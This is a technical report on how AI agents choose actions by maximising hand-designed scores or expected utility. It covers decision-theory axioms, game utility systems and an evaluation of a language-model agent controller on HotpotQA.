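# Choosing the highest-scoring action and maximising expected utility in AI agents

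## What are an action score, an argmax and an expected utility?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next. Many agents now run on a large language model, a program that is trained on text and can write answers, operate software and fetch documents. Such an agent makes many small choices in a row, such as whether to answer, look something up, run a tool or stop. A common way to choose is to compute a number for every available action and take the action with the largest number.

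A designer can score an action with a formula that adds up whatever seems to make the action worth taking and subtracts whatever counts against it. The designer can also compute the action's expected utility by multiplying how good each possible result would be by its probability and adding up the products. Expected utility has a theory behind it that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli's work on gambles in 1738 and includes the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. A formula written for a particular job usually has no such theory behind it, but engineers often call both numbers "utility".

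### One assistant, three actions

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how much they can spend on a hotel in Lisbon. The limit depends on whether the company or a client is paying for the trip, and the employee has not said which. The assistant can guess that the company is paying and answer now, or it can search the travel records or ask the employee before answering.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this choice in language-model agents that handle purchases without initially knowing the binding requirement. A policy decides when each agent searches, works or asks a human. A search returns six documents, which include the relevant one only if the search succeeds. The rest are decoys, such as drafts and superseded revisions. The search cost is 0.1 in some runs and 1.5 in others, and in some runs the human is often unavailable.

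An *action*, a, is an option open to the agent at that moment. An *outcome*, o, is a result described in as much detail as anyone cares about, such as "the employee gets the right limit after a short wait". The *state*, s, is the information the agent has when it chooses: the question, the records it has already read and the number of steps so far. This is the usage in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, and the *Introduction* to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on that field (2018) recommends it. Decision theorists use "state" for facts outside the agent's control that determine how an action turns out, such as who is really paying for the trip. Here "state" has the reinforcement-learning sense unless the text mentions the other. P(o | a, s) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a in state s.

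An *action score* S(a, s) is a number for an available action that ranks it against the others. The score rule is:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a S(a, s)$$

The expected-utility rule needs a *utility function* U, which assigns a number to each outcome:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a, s)\, U(o)$$

Both rules use *argmax*, which returns the option with the largest value. The maximum is the value itself. If searching scores 0.70 and every other action scores less, the argmax is "search" and the maximum is 0.70. The course chapter *Making decisions* (2025) suggests picking among tied options with equal probability. This limits the damage from small errors in the utilities and makes the agent harder for an opponent to predict.

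An agent using the score rule and an agent using the expected-utility rule both maximise a number, but the numbers mean different things. Expected utility is an action score that must be calculated from the probabilities and utilities of outcomes, while the score rule allows S to be any formula.

### The example in numbers

Suppose the designer scores each action as its gain minus half its cost, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Gain is an estimate of how much the action would help, and cost is an estimate of the burden it puts on the user and the system. The factor of 0.5 on cost is a *weight* that sets how much gain the agent will give up to avoid a unit of cost.

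To apply the expected-utility rule, suppose a correct answer is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. Searching first subtracts 1 from that value, and asking the employee first subtracts 3. This gives six outcomes, ranging from 10 for a correct answer given immediately to −3 for a wrong answer given after a question. Searching leads to the correct answer with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.0.

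| Action | Gain | Cost | Score | Chance of a right answer | Expected utility, wrong answer worth 0 | Expected utility, wrong answer worth −40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 7.0 | −5.0 |
| Search | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.70** | 0.90 | **8.0** | 4.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 6.8 | **6.0** |

Both rules choose searching when a wrong answer is useless but harmless. Suppose instead that the employee is about to make a non-refundable hotel booking and would have to pay the bill if the limit were wrong. If a wrong answer has a utility of −40, the expected-utility rule chooses asking. Searching and asking have equal expected utility when a wrong answer is at −15, and asking is better below that. The action score doesn't change, because neither of its terms depends on how bad a mistake would be.

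The designer could lower the weight on cost. With a weight of 0.2, searching scores 0.76 and asking scores 0.78, so the assistant asks. But it then also asks when a mistake would be harmless, which bothers people unnecessarily. Adding a term for the stakes would fix this case, and a language model estimating the gain might consider the stakes without being told to, although the formula guarantees neither.

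### Why the order of outcomes is not enough

The six outcomes are in the same order in both versions of the example, but changing the distances between them changed the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* makes the same point with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. If staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

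Numbers are *ordinal* if only their order is meaningful, and *cardinal* if the distances between them are meaningful too. The expected-utility rule needs cardinal utilities, but action scores need only be ordinal. Once every action has a score, doubling the scores, cubing them or applying any other function that preserves their order does not change the argmax.

The standard way to measure the distances between utilities is with gambles, which decision theorists call lotteries. *One-Off Decisions*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, applies this method to a delivery robot that might fall down the stairs on its way to collect the mail. The robot can take a short route or a long one that is safer but much slower, and it can wear pads that make an accident less severe but add weight. Two routes, pads or no pads, and an accident or none make eight outcomes. The designer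 gives the best outcome, a quick arrival without pads, a utility of 100 and the worst a utility of 0, then sets each of the other utilities by comparing that outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst. For example, an accident on the short route with pads has utility 35 if the designer is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst.

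The method assumes that the designer can answer such questions consistently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the conditions that consistent answers must meet.

### The axioms and what they give

They put four conditions on preferences between lotteries.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference means being equally happy with either, so an agent with no view at all violates the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) doubts that a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* (third edition, 2023), however, argues that an agent has to act, and that by acting it at least implicitly prefers one result to another.

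*Transitivity* means that an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. The usual defence is the money pump. Someone who has circular preferences and starts with C will pay a little to swap it for A, then accept B in exchange for A and C in exchange for B, ending up with C again and less money.

*Continuity* requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For the delivery robot, the break-even point is 35%. People often object that no chance of winning ten dollars could make up for a risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

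*Independence* is the condition that mixing the same third possibility into two options, with the same probability, does not change which is better. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin of the same bias that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. People often violate this condition. In a version of a problem due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a sure 2,400 dollars over a draw from a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay 2,500 dollars, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. If the 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the option that can pay 2,500 dollars.

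By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. U is unique up to a positive rescaling and a shift, so xU + y represents the same preferences as long as x is above zero. Multiplying every utility in the hotel example by 4 and adding 1 changes the expected utilities of searching and asking from 8.0 and 6.8 to 33 and 28.2, so searching still ranks higher. Zero has no special meaning on such a scale, and a utility of 10 is not "twice as good" as a utility of 5.

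The theorem derives numerical utilities from an agent's preferences. An agent can satisfy the axioms without ever multiplying a probability by a utility, and an agent built around a formula labelled "utility" can still violate them. Whether rationality requires the axioms is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rival theories, groups the objections under unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

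Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in roulette, but nobody gives the hotel assistant its 0.9. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. If someone would rather stake a prize on "the company is paying" than on "a client is paying", Savage takes this to mean that they think the company is more likely to be paying. With enough such comparisons and a longer list of axioms, the preferences determine a single probability function and a utility function that is again unique up to rescaling and shift.

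Savage's theory requires the agent to have preferences over a very large set of imaginary options, including acts that yield the same outcome whatever the facts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes's objection that such acts are implausible. For example, no act can bring bliss to everyone in a world where a meteor has killed everyone.

### Four numbers that share a name

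In papers about agents, "utility" may mean a number attached to an action, an outcome, a single step or everything that follows a step. *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attaches it to actions. Its U(a | s) is the estimated gain from an action minus penalties for cost, uncertainty and redundancy. The paper states that these terms are not calibrated probabilities, which would match how often things happen. This report calls such a number an action score. *Value of Information* (2026) covers almost the same decision, whether to ask the user another question or commit to an action, but defines U(θ, a) as how well action a fits the user's true goal θ, which the agent cannot see. An action paired with the user's true goal is an outcome, so this U is a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The agent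 maximises the expected value of U minus the cost of the conversation.

In reinforcement learning, a *reward* is a number the agent receives after a single step. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment on, usually with later rewards discounted, and a *value function* gives the expected return. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes a can-collecting robot with a battery. Driving home to recharge earns a reward of zero, while waiting may bring a can, so a robot that considered only the next reward would have no reason to recharge. Recharging can still have the higher value, because a robot with a full battery can search for cans.

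The chapter also defines the value of an action a in state s as the expected return from taking a in s and then following a given policy. This value is both an action score and an expectation. If the hotel assistant gets a reward of −1 for searching and then 10 or 0 for its answer, with no discounting, the value of searching is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.0, the same as its expected utility in the table.

The match depends on whether the user's preferences can be expressed as a reward for each step, and Bowling and colleagues worked out when they can. They apply the four axioms to whole histories of observations and actions, which gives each history a utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility from that step. But that reward may depend on everything that happened before, and a practical agent usually needs one it can compute from only the latest observation and action. They therefore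 add a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step. An employee who doesn't mind the assistant's first question but is furious at the third has preferences that break the axiom, unless the assistant's observations include a count of the questions so far. A fixed penalty of 3 per question would misrepresent this employee's preferences.

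## What does a hand-designed score measure?

Game programmers have used scores to choose characters' actions for decades. In *The Sims* (2000), a game about running a household, each character has needs such as food, rest and company, and each object in the house can satisfy some of them. The game combines the strength of a need with the amount an object offers, then adjusts for the character's personality and distance from the object, to score everything the character could do next. Programmers call this a *utility system*, or utility AI.

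### Scores for believable characters

*Design Patterns for the Configuration of Utility-Based AI* (Dill, Pursel and colleagues, 2012) describes such a system for characters in military training simulations. The program recalculates the scores as the situation changes. A *response curve* converts a fact about the situation into a number. In the paper's example, the importance of reloading is the cube of the fraction of ammunition a soldier has used. With a 28-round magazine, the importance is 0.125 when 14 rounds remain, about 0.42 when seven remain and 0.8 when two remain.

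The reload curve doesn't include the probability of running out of ammunition in a firefight, or a measure of how bad that would be. A designer who thinks the soldier reloads too early can set the curve to zero until the magazine is three-quarters empty. Dill and colleagues call such values "meaningless in isolation", because a reload score of 0.42 has no effect until the program compares it with the scores for taking cover or firing.

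The ranks in this system measure what a character has to do next to be believable, rather than how good the outcome is for the character. Ordinary behaviour has a rank of about 0 and combat a rank of about 10. A rank of 1,000,000 is reserved for reactions that the character can't control, such as stumbling backwards or dying when a bullet hits. Dying therefore gets the highest score in the system, even though it is a bad outcome for the character.

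Some game designers take the option with the highest score. Others draw an option at random, with probabilities in proportion to the scores:

$$P(a) = \frac{S(a,s)}{\sum_b S(b,s)}$$

Dill and colleagues' program keeps only the options in the top rank, drops any that "would look stupid if selected", and picks randomly from the rest, with each option's chance proportional to its score. The result therefore depends on the ratios between scores as well as their order. With scores of 3 and 1, the better option has a 75% chance of being picked. Cubing the scores doesn't change which option scores highest, but it raises that option's chance to 96%.

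In *The Sims 3*, characters who are doing badly are more likely to choose low-scoring actions, which is a sensible way to portray a bad day but doesn't help the character recover from it. In PC Gamer's *'Sims don't plan anything' says former Sims 4 developer*, David Graham, the lead AI programmer on the original release of *The Sims 4*, explains that the characters never plan. They repeatedly choose the next thing they want, so a character can't decide to go to bed early in order to exercise before work. Graham tried to add planning but thinks it was right that the idea never got through. Planning could have improved the characters' decisions but made the game worse. A player who saw a character go to bed before it was tired would think this was a bug unless the game could show the reason, and characters with too much autonomy would leave the player with little to do but watch.

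Researchers disagree about whether scoring produces believable characters. *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2025) argues that utility AI is unsuitable for human-like behaviour because it depends on scoring, while Dill and colleagues recommend it partly for its believability. Both judge the method by how the character appears to an observer.

The way a designer combines ratings also affects what the score measures. Suppose one action has a single rating of 0.8 and another has three ratings of 0.8. Adding the ratings gives 0.8 and 2.4, which favours the action with more ratings. Multiplying them gives 0.8 and 0.51, which favours the action with fewer. In both cases the score partly measures how many considerations the designer listed. Averaging avoids this problem but lets a good rating make up for a terrible one.

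### The four terms of Liu and colleagues' controller

The controller that Liu and colleagues built for language-model agents applies the same method to a different kind of choice. It has five actions: respond with an answer, retrieve more information, call a tool, verify an earlier result, or stop. It scores each one with this formula:

$$U(a \mid s) = \text{Gain}(a \mid s) - \lambda_1\,\text{StepCost}(a \mid s) - \lambda_2\,\text{Uncertainty}(a \mid s) - \lambda_3\,\text{Redundancy}(a \mid s)$$

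The three λs are weights. The language model estimates signals such as gain and uncertainty, and the controller clips them to between 0 and 1, so an estimate of 1.3 counts as 1. The terms are four different kinds of quantity, although the formula looks uniform.

**Gain**, an estimate of how much the action would help, is the term closest to the value of an outcome and the only one that can raise a score. But it combines the probability of success with the value of success, which the expected-utility rule keeps separate. A gain of 0.4 might mean a 40% chance of fixing the answer completely or a certain but partial improvement. If new evidence makes success less likely, the model has to re-estimate the whole gain, because the formula has no separate probability to update.

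*From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), which covers agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, does separate likelihood from gain. Its score multiplies the likelihood of a scenario by how much the action would help in that scenario, then subtracts a weighted cost. For example, if an agent last saw its collaborator in the kitchen, "the collaborator is still there" gets a high likelihood. This score is closer to an expected utility, although a language model estimates both the likelihood and the gain. Apart from the action's cost, the formula also ignores what happens if the scenario is false. If the agent walks to the kitchen and finds it empty, the score accounts for the walk but not for the delay, even if the delay ruins the task.

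**StepCost** is a proxy for the resources a step uses. The default version assigns a standard value to each kind of step instead of measuring the step's actual time or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Liu and colleagues also tested one version based on actual tokens and another based on actual time. All three versions used between 1,273 and 1,309 tokens per question, a difference of less than 3%, and the token-based version used the most.

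**Uncertainty** describes the agent's state of knowledge. It is neither good nor bad in itself, and how it affects the choice depends on what the agent is unsure about and which actions would resolve it.

**Redundancy** measures how much an action resembles what the agent has already done. Dill and colleagues use a similar term for a game character, a sniper whose rank for firing starts at 10 and drops by 2 for each shot already taken, because every shot makes him easier to spot. A repeated search, by contrast, probably won't find anything new. If the model already lowers its estimate of gain for that reason, the formula counts the drawback twice. Redundancy can also be misleading, because repeating a search with one corrected name may be exactly what the agent needs.

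### Terms that cancel

A term affects an argmax only if it differs between actions. Suppose a score consists of a part f that depends on the action and a part c that depends only on the state. For any two actions a and b:

$$S(a,s) - S(b,s) = [f(a,s) + c(s)] - [f(b,s) + c(s)] = f(a,s) - f(b,s)$$

The common part c cancels in every comparison, so the same action scores highest whether c is 0 or 1,000. If the controller's uncertainty term were a single number for how unsure the agent is at that moment, it would not affect which action scores highest, whatever its weight.

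*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, 2026) presents software for simulated worlds that people share with AI characters. The characters can share resources, negotiate, attack others or wait, among other things. Each takes the action with the highest total of four terms, which cover personal values, social norms, fairness and possible deception. The deception term measures the distance between the character's beliefs and what it thinks the others believe, and the software applies it when messages or actions contradict each other. The term doesn't depend on the action being considered, so a character that suspects deception subtracts the same amount from "sharing resources with others" as from "declaring war", and chooses what it would have chosen anyway. For suspicion to change the choice, the penalty would have to be larger for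 actions that rely on trust.

The controller for language-model reasoning in *HyPER* (2026) avoids the problem. It scores four actions by averaging a few statistics for each, including entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are. It adds a third of the entropy to the score for the "single token" action and subtracts a third from the score for doing nothing. If entropy rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the first score goes up by 0.2 and the second goes down by 0.2. A single fact about the state can change the choice because the designers specified which action it favours.

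Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which action scores highest, but it can change the outcome under other selection rules. If an agent chooses at random in proportion to score, adding 2 to scores of 3 and 1 lowers the better option's chance from 75% to 62.5%. A shared change can also matter when a rule uses a cut-off. *Utility Skill*, an unsigned instruction file that adapts Liu and colleagues' formula for coding agents, normally ends the agent's run if every action except stopping scores below −0.5. A penalty common to all actions can therefore end the run without changing their order.

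### One step with invented numbers

Suppose the hotel assistant from the earlier example has searched once and found a policy that sets one limit for trips the company pays for and another for trips a client pays for. It now has to choose its next step. The numbers here are invented, and each weight is 0.5.

| Action | Gain | Step cost | Redundancy | Score before uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
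| Respond | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Retrieve | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.55** |
| Call a tool | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Verify | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum for retrieving is 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so the assistant searches again. The next table shows three ways of subtracting the uncertainty term. The number in brackets is the uncertainty before weighting.

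| Action | Same for all actions | Doubt left about the answer | Doubt about what the action will produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | 0.15 (0.6) | 0.05 (0.8) | **0.40** (0.1) |
| Retrieve | **0.25** (0.6) | **0.40** (0.3) | 0.25 (0.6) |
| Call a tool | 0.05 (0.6) | 0.20 (0.3) | 0.10 (0.5) |
| Verify | −0.05 (0.6) | 0.05 (0.4) | 0.05 (0.4) |
| Stop | −0.30 (0.6) | −0.40 (0.8) | 0 (0) |

If every action has the same uncertainty, retrieving still beats responding by 0.10. If uncertainty means the doubt that would remain about the answer, responding gets a large penalty and retrieving wins by more. But if it means doubt about what the action will produce, the search gets the penalty because the assistant can't foresee its results, so the assistant answers without knowing who is paying. A language model that has to rate "uncertainty" from 0 to 1 could reasonably use either meaning.

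The controller also has no action for asking the user, so no choice of weights could make it ask. In the original example, the expected-utility rule selected that action when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

### The test on 200 questions

Liu and colleagues tested the controller on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one article. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the controller with fixed sequences of steps, a simple threshold rule and ReAct, a free-form loop in which the model alternates between reasoning in text and taking actions.

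| Method | F1 | Tokens per question | F1 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | **0.2662** | 546.6 | **0.487** |
| Controller, default | 0.2360 | 1,294.2 | 0.182 |
| Controller, cost in tokens | 0.2562 | 1,308.6 | 0.196 |
| Controller, cost in time | 0.2447 | 1,272.9 | 0.192 |
| Controller, redundancy by meaning | 0.2370 | 1,156.6 | 0.205 |
| Fixed steps, minimal | 0.1625 | 451.2 | 0.360 |
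| Fixed steps, two searches | 0.1698 | 514.1 | 0.330 |
| Fixed steps, search and verify | 0.0630 | 1,041.2 | 0.061 |
| Threshold rule | 0.1255 | 350.3 | 0.358 |

The controller gave better answers than any of the fixed sequences, but ReAct did better still, with fewer than half as many tokens and in about half the time. No version of the controller beat ReAct on either F1 or tokens, so no trade-off between answer quality and token use would favour the controller in this test.

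The controller's reported token saving of 10.6% comes from comparing two of its own versions. The default penalises an action for redundancy only if it exactly matches an earlier one, while the other version also penalises actions with a similar meaning. The second version reduced token use from 1,294.2 to 1,156.6, which is still more than twice as many as ReAct used. F1 was almost unchanged, but the agent was about 18% slower. Average tool calls fell from 1.56 to 1.40, while the calls that Liu and colleagues counted as redundant fell only from 0.44 to 0.43, so most of the reduction came from other calls. *Utility Skill* cites a token saving of about 10% as its reason for giving redundancy a weight of 0.8, but doesn't mention what the saving is relative to.

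### What happened without each term

Liu and colleagues also ran *ablations*, removing one part of the controller at a time. The full controller's numbers differ slightly from those in the main comparison.

| Version | F1 | Tokens per question | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 0.2383 | 1,273.3 | |
| Without gain | 0.2621 | 2,716.6 | +113% |
| Without uncertainty | 0.2487 | 1,669.7 | +31% |
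| Without redundancy | 0.2435 | 1,792.7 | +41% |
| Without the stop rule | 0.2621 | 2,716.6 | +113% |

Every ablation raised both F1 and token use. The F1 increases are small. One more fully correct answer in 200 adds 0.005 to the average, so removing the redundancy term gained the equivalent of one correct answer, removing uncertainty two, and removing gain about five. Chance could account for differences of that size, but it is a much less likely explanation for the increases in token use. The terms reduced the agent's token use, and I see no sign in these results that any of them improved its answers.

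Without gain, the agent used more than twice as many tokens, and its F1 and token count exactly matched those of the version without the stop rule. This is surprising because gain is the only term in the formula that favours acting, so removing it might be expected to make the agent stop sooner. The likely explanation is that gain serves mainly as a signal for when to stop. Liu and colleagues' other measurements fit this. The agent almost never continued when estimated gain was in the lowest band, and continued much more often in the middle and upper bands. That pattern is evidence that the controller follows the gain estimate, but it can't show that the estimate is right.

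The formula doesn't show whether the uncertainty term affects the agent's behaviour, but removing the term in an ablation raised token use by 31%. The term must therefore either have differed between actions or have influenced when the agent stopped. If it had been equal for all actions and had affected only the argmax, removing it would have changed nothing.

### The case for the design

Liu and colleagues recommend their controller because people can inspect its decisions, it is cheap to build, and a designer can adjust its behaviour without retraining a model. They don't claim that it performs best.

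The controller is easier to inspect than ReAct. If it searches for a third time, a developer can see which term in the formula decided the choice, while ReAct leaves only a written chain of reasoning to interpret. The ablations make good use of this by linking each part of the formula to an amount of spending. But an action's gain of 0.6 is only the model's guess. The correlation between estimated gain and final F1 was 0.148, so in a linear fit estimated gain accounts for about 2% of the variation in F1. The correlation for uncertainty was 0.013, which is practically zero.

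These correlations are a rough test because gain is supposed to measure the improvement from one action, while F1 measures the quality of the final answer. An agent that already has the right answer should report a low gain from another search and still get a high F1, which would lower the correlation even if the gain estimate were perfect. A fairer test would run the same question with and without the action and compare the difference in F1 with the predicted gain. Until someone does this, the evidence that the gain term measures this improvement is weak.

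Liu and colleagues describe gain and uncertainty only as useful control signals that the model estimates for itself, not as calibrated probabilities. This description fits the results, but it weakens the reason for subtracting one term from another. "Gain minus half the cost" is a sensible balance only if a gain of 0.3 means roughly the same improvement from one question to the next. Otherwise the weights are settings that made the agent behave acceptably on the questions its designers tried, much like the response curve for reloading.

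The controller is easy to build because it needs no training data, but it used many tokens in this test. Its penalties roughly halved token use compared with the version without a stop rule. That saving matters to anyone already committed to this kind of controller, but someone choosing between methods would compare the controller with ReAct.

Avoiding retraining is most useful when a designer's priorities change often, because the designer can rebalance quality and cost by changing one number. *ToolOrchestra* instead trains a model with 8 billion parameters to decide which other models and tools to call, rewarding it for correct answers, low cost and following the user's preferences about tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, it scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for the much larger GPT-5, and was about 2.5 times as cost-efficient. ToolOrchestra and the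 system with the hand-designed score were given different tests, so their results don't show which would do better on the same one. Even with training, someone still has to decide how much to reward a correct answer relative to a low cost.

Adjusting a score helps only if it leads to the right action at the right moment. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), which studies when tool-using agents should act and when they should hold back, compares controllers with the policy of always taking whichever single action works best on average. Perfect choices would have added 0.1107 to that policy's utility. The paper's own controller achieved 8.3% of this improvement, and a cost-aware rule from earlier work achieved 2.2%. Adding a separate constant to each action's score or giving each action its own threshold made rare actions more common. Asking rose from 0.2% to 10.8% of choices, and irreversible commitments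 from 0.7% to 21.1%, but utility fell by 0.0014 and 0.0066. By comparison, the controller's entire advantage over always taking the same action was about 0.009.

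## When does the highest score coincide with the highest expected utility?

A hand-designed score with no theoretical basis can still select the same action as expected utility, because the choice depends only on which action ranks highest. A designer can often tell in advance whether it will by checking how the score accounts for chance, how it combines its terms and how far into the future it extends.

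### Certain and uncertain outcomes

Suppose each action a leads to one known outcome, o(a). The sum in the expected-utility rule then has a single term with probability 1, so the expected utility of a is just U(o(a)). Let g be any function that preserves order, such as cubing. For any two actions a and b:

$$g(U(o(a))) > g(U(o(b))) \iff U(o(a)) > U(o(b))$$

An agent that scores actions by g(U(o(a))) therefore makes the same choices as one that uses U. The designer has to rank the outcomes correctly but doesn't have to specify how much better one is than another.

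Chess programs that use *minimax* search several moves ahead, score each position they reach with a hand-designed evaluation function, and assume that the opponent will always reply with the move that is worst for the program. According to Penn Engineering's *Adversarial Search*, Alan Turing's 1948 evaluation function was the total value of one side's pieces minus the total value of the other's. IBM's Deep Blue later used more than 8,000 features. Minimax only compares the scores with each other, so applying any increasing function to all of them doesn't change which move it chooses. For example, a program that cubed every evaluation would play exactly the same moves.

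In backgammon the players roll dice before they move, so a program has to average over the rolls. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 2 with probability 0.9 and one worth 3 with probability 0.1, while move B leads to positions worth 1 and 4 with the same probabilities. Move A has the higher average, 2.1 against 1.3. If the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 20, 30 and 400, their order stays the same, but move B now has the higher average, 40.9 against 21.

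| Move | Original values (90%, 10%) | Average | New values (90%, 10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | **2.1** | 20, 30 | 21 |
| B | 1, 4 | 1.3 | 1, 400 | **40.9** |

The program switches from A to B, although the positions are still ranked in the same order. *Rational Decisions*, a lecture by Russell and Song for an AI course at Berkeley, uses one set of numbers to contrast games with and without chance. One move leads to 0 or 40 and the other to 20 or 30. If the opponent picks the result, the second move is better because its worst case is 20 instead of 0, and it remains better if all four values are squared. If a coin flip decides the result, the second move is still better, with an average of 25 against 20, but squaring the values makes the first move better, with an average of 800 against 650.

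Only the rescaling and shifting that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows is safe for every gamble. To see why, put the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. An outcome with utility u is then exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u and the worst otherwise. If a designer replaces U with g(U), the agent stays indifferent between the two only if

$$g(u) = u\,g(1) + (1-u)\,g(0)$$

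and this is the equation of a straight line.

The mistake is easy to make with numbers that look like probabilities. UMass' *Adversarial Search Continued* (2011), a set of lecture slides, warns about evaluations that are a non-linear function of the chance of winning. Suppose a backgammon program rates each position by the square of that chance. A move that leads for certain to a position with a 60% chance of winning scores 0.36. A move that leads with equal probability to a 20% or a 90% position wins only 55% of the time, but it scores (0.04 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.425, so the program plays the worse move. This happens because the program squares the chances before averaging them. Squaring each move's average chance instead would leave the moves in the right order, and only the order affects the choice.

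Most steps that a language-model agent takes have uncertain outcomes. A search, for example, may or may not find the document. Ranking the possible outcomes from best to worst is then usually not enough to choose an action. It is enough when a single action is at least as likely as any other to achieve each outcome or a better one. If two searches cost the same and one finds the document more often, the agent should run that one, however much the document is worth.

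### Adding up attributes

Most hand-designed scores are sums. Suppose an outcome has several attributes, such as whether the answer was right and how long the user waited, and suppose its utility is the sum of one function for each attribute. The expected utility of an action is then:

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a, s) \sum_i f_i(x_i(o)) = \sum_i E[f_i(x_i) \mid a, s]$$

Here x_i(o) is the level of attribute i in outcome o, and E[…] is a probability-weighted average. The designer can estimate each attribute separately and add the results, even if the attributes are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

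If each f_i is just a weight times x_i, the expected utility is a weighted sum of expected attributes, which is the form most designers write down. If f_i is curved, its term has to average f_i(x_i) instead of x_i. For example, if the annoyance of waiting is the square of the minutes waited, a certain wait of five minutes has an annoyance of 25, while an even chance of zero or ten minutes has an expected annoyance of 50, although the expected wait is the same.

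The hotel assistant from the start of this report meets the condition, because the burden of a search or a question is the same whether the answer turns out right or wrong. When a wrong answer is worth 0, the expected utility of each action is 10 times the chance of a right answer, minus the burden. When a wrong answer is worth −40, it is 50 times that chance, minus the burden, minus 40. The 40 is subtracted for every action, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The actions can therefore be ranked by a weighted sum in which the weight on being right equals the utility of a right answer minus the utility of a wrong one. A score of this form would have chosen searching when a wrong answer was worth 0 and asking when it was worth −40. But the weight would have to rise from 10 to 50 with the stakes, and a hand-designed score usually has fixed weights.

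Utility is a sum over attributes if and only if the attributes meet a condition that decision theorists call *additive independence*. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, define attributes as additively independent if the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute, taken on its own, the same probabilities. For example, the agent cares how likely a right answer is and how likely a long wait is, but not whether the two tend to occur together.

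Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* is the standard work on the subject. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a course module based on it, gives a test with two coin flips. For the assistant, one coin gives either a right answer at once or a wrong answer after a long wait. The other gives either a right answer after a long wait or a wrong answer at once. Both coins offer a 50% chance of a right answer and a 50% chance of a long wait. If utility is a sum, both have the same expected utility, because they average the same four terms. The reverse also holds. Set the utility of a wrong answer after a long wait to 0, and indifference between the coins means that

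$$u(\text{right, at once}) = u(\text{right, late}) + u(\text{wrong, at once})$$

so the value of having both advantages is the sum of their separate values.

An employee with a deadline fails the test if the booking closes before a slow answer arrives, because a right answer is then worth 10 at once and nothing later. The coin that can give a right answer at once is worth 5, and the other is worth 0.

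In Bacchus and Grove's example, being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. A lottery that gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4 has an expected utility of 2. A lottery with an even chance of both or neither has an expected utility of 2.5. Both lotteries give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so any weighted sum of the two chances is the same for both.

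With a small change, the weighted sum favours the worse lottery instead of tying the two. Suppose the chance of health in the lottery with four combinations rises to 55%, still independent of wealth. Its expected utility becomes 2.15, below the other lottery's 2.5, but any weighted sum with positive weights now ranks it higher.

The example satisfies a weaker condition, which Bacchus and Grove call *utility independence*. The agent prefers a better chance of health whether or not it is wealthy, and a better chance of wealth whether or not it is healthy. A designer who checks only whether more of each attribute is better will wrongly conclude that a sum is fine.

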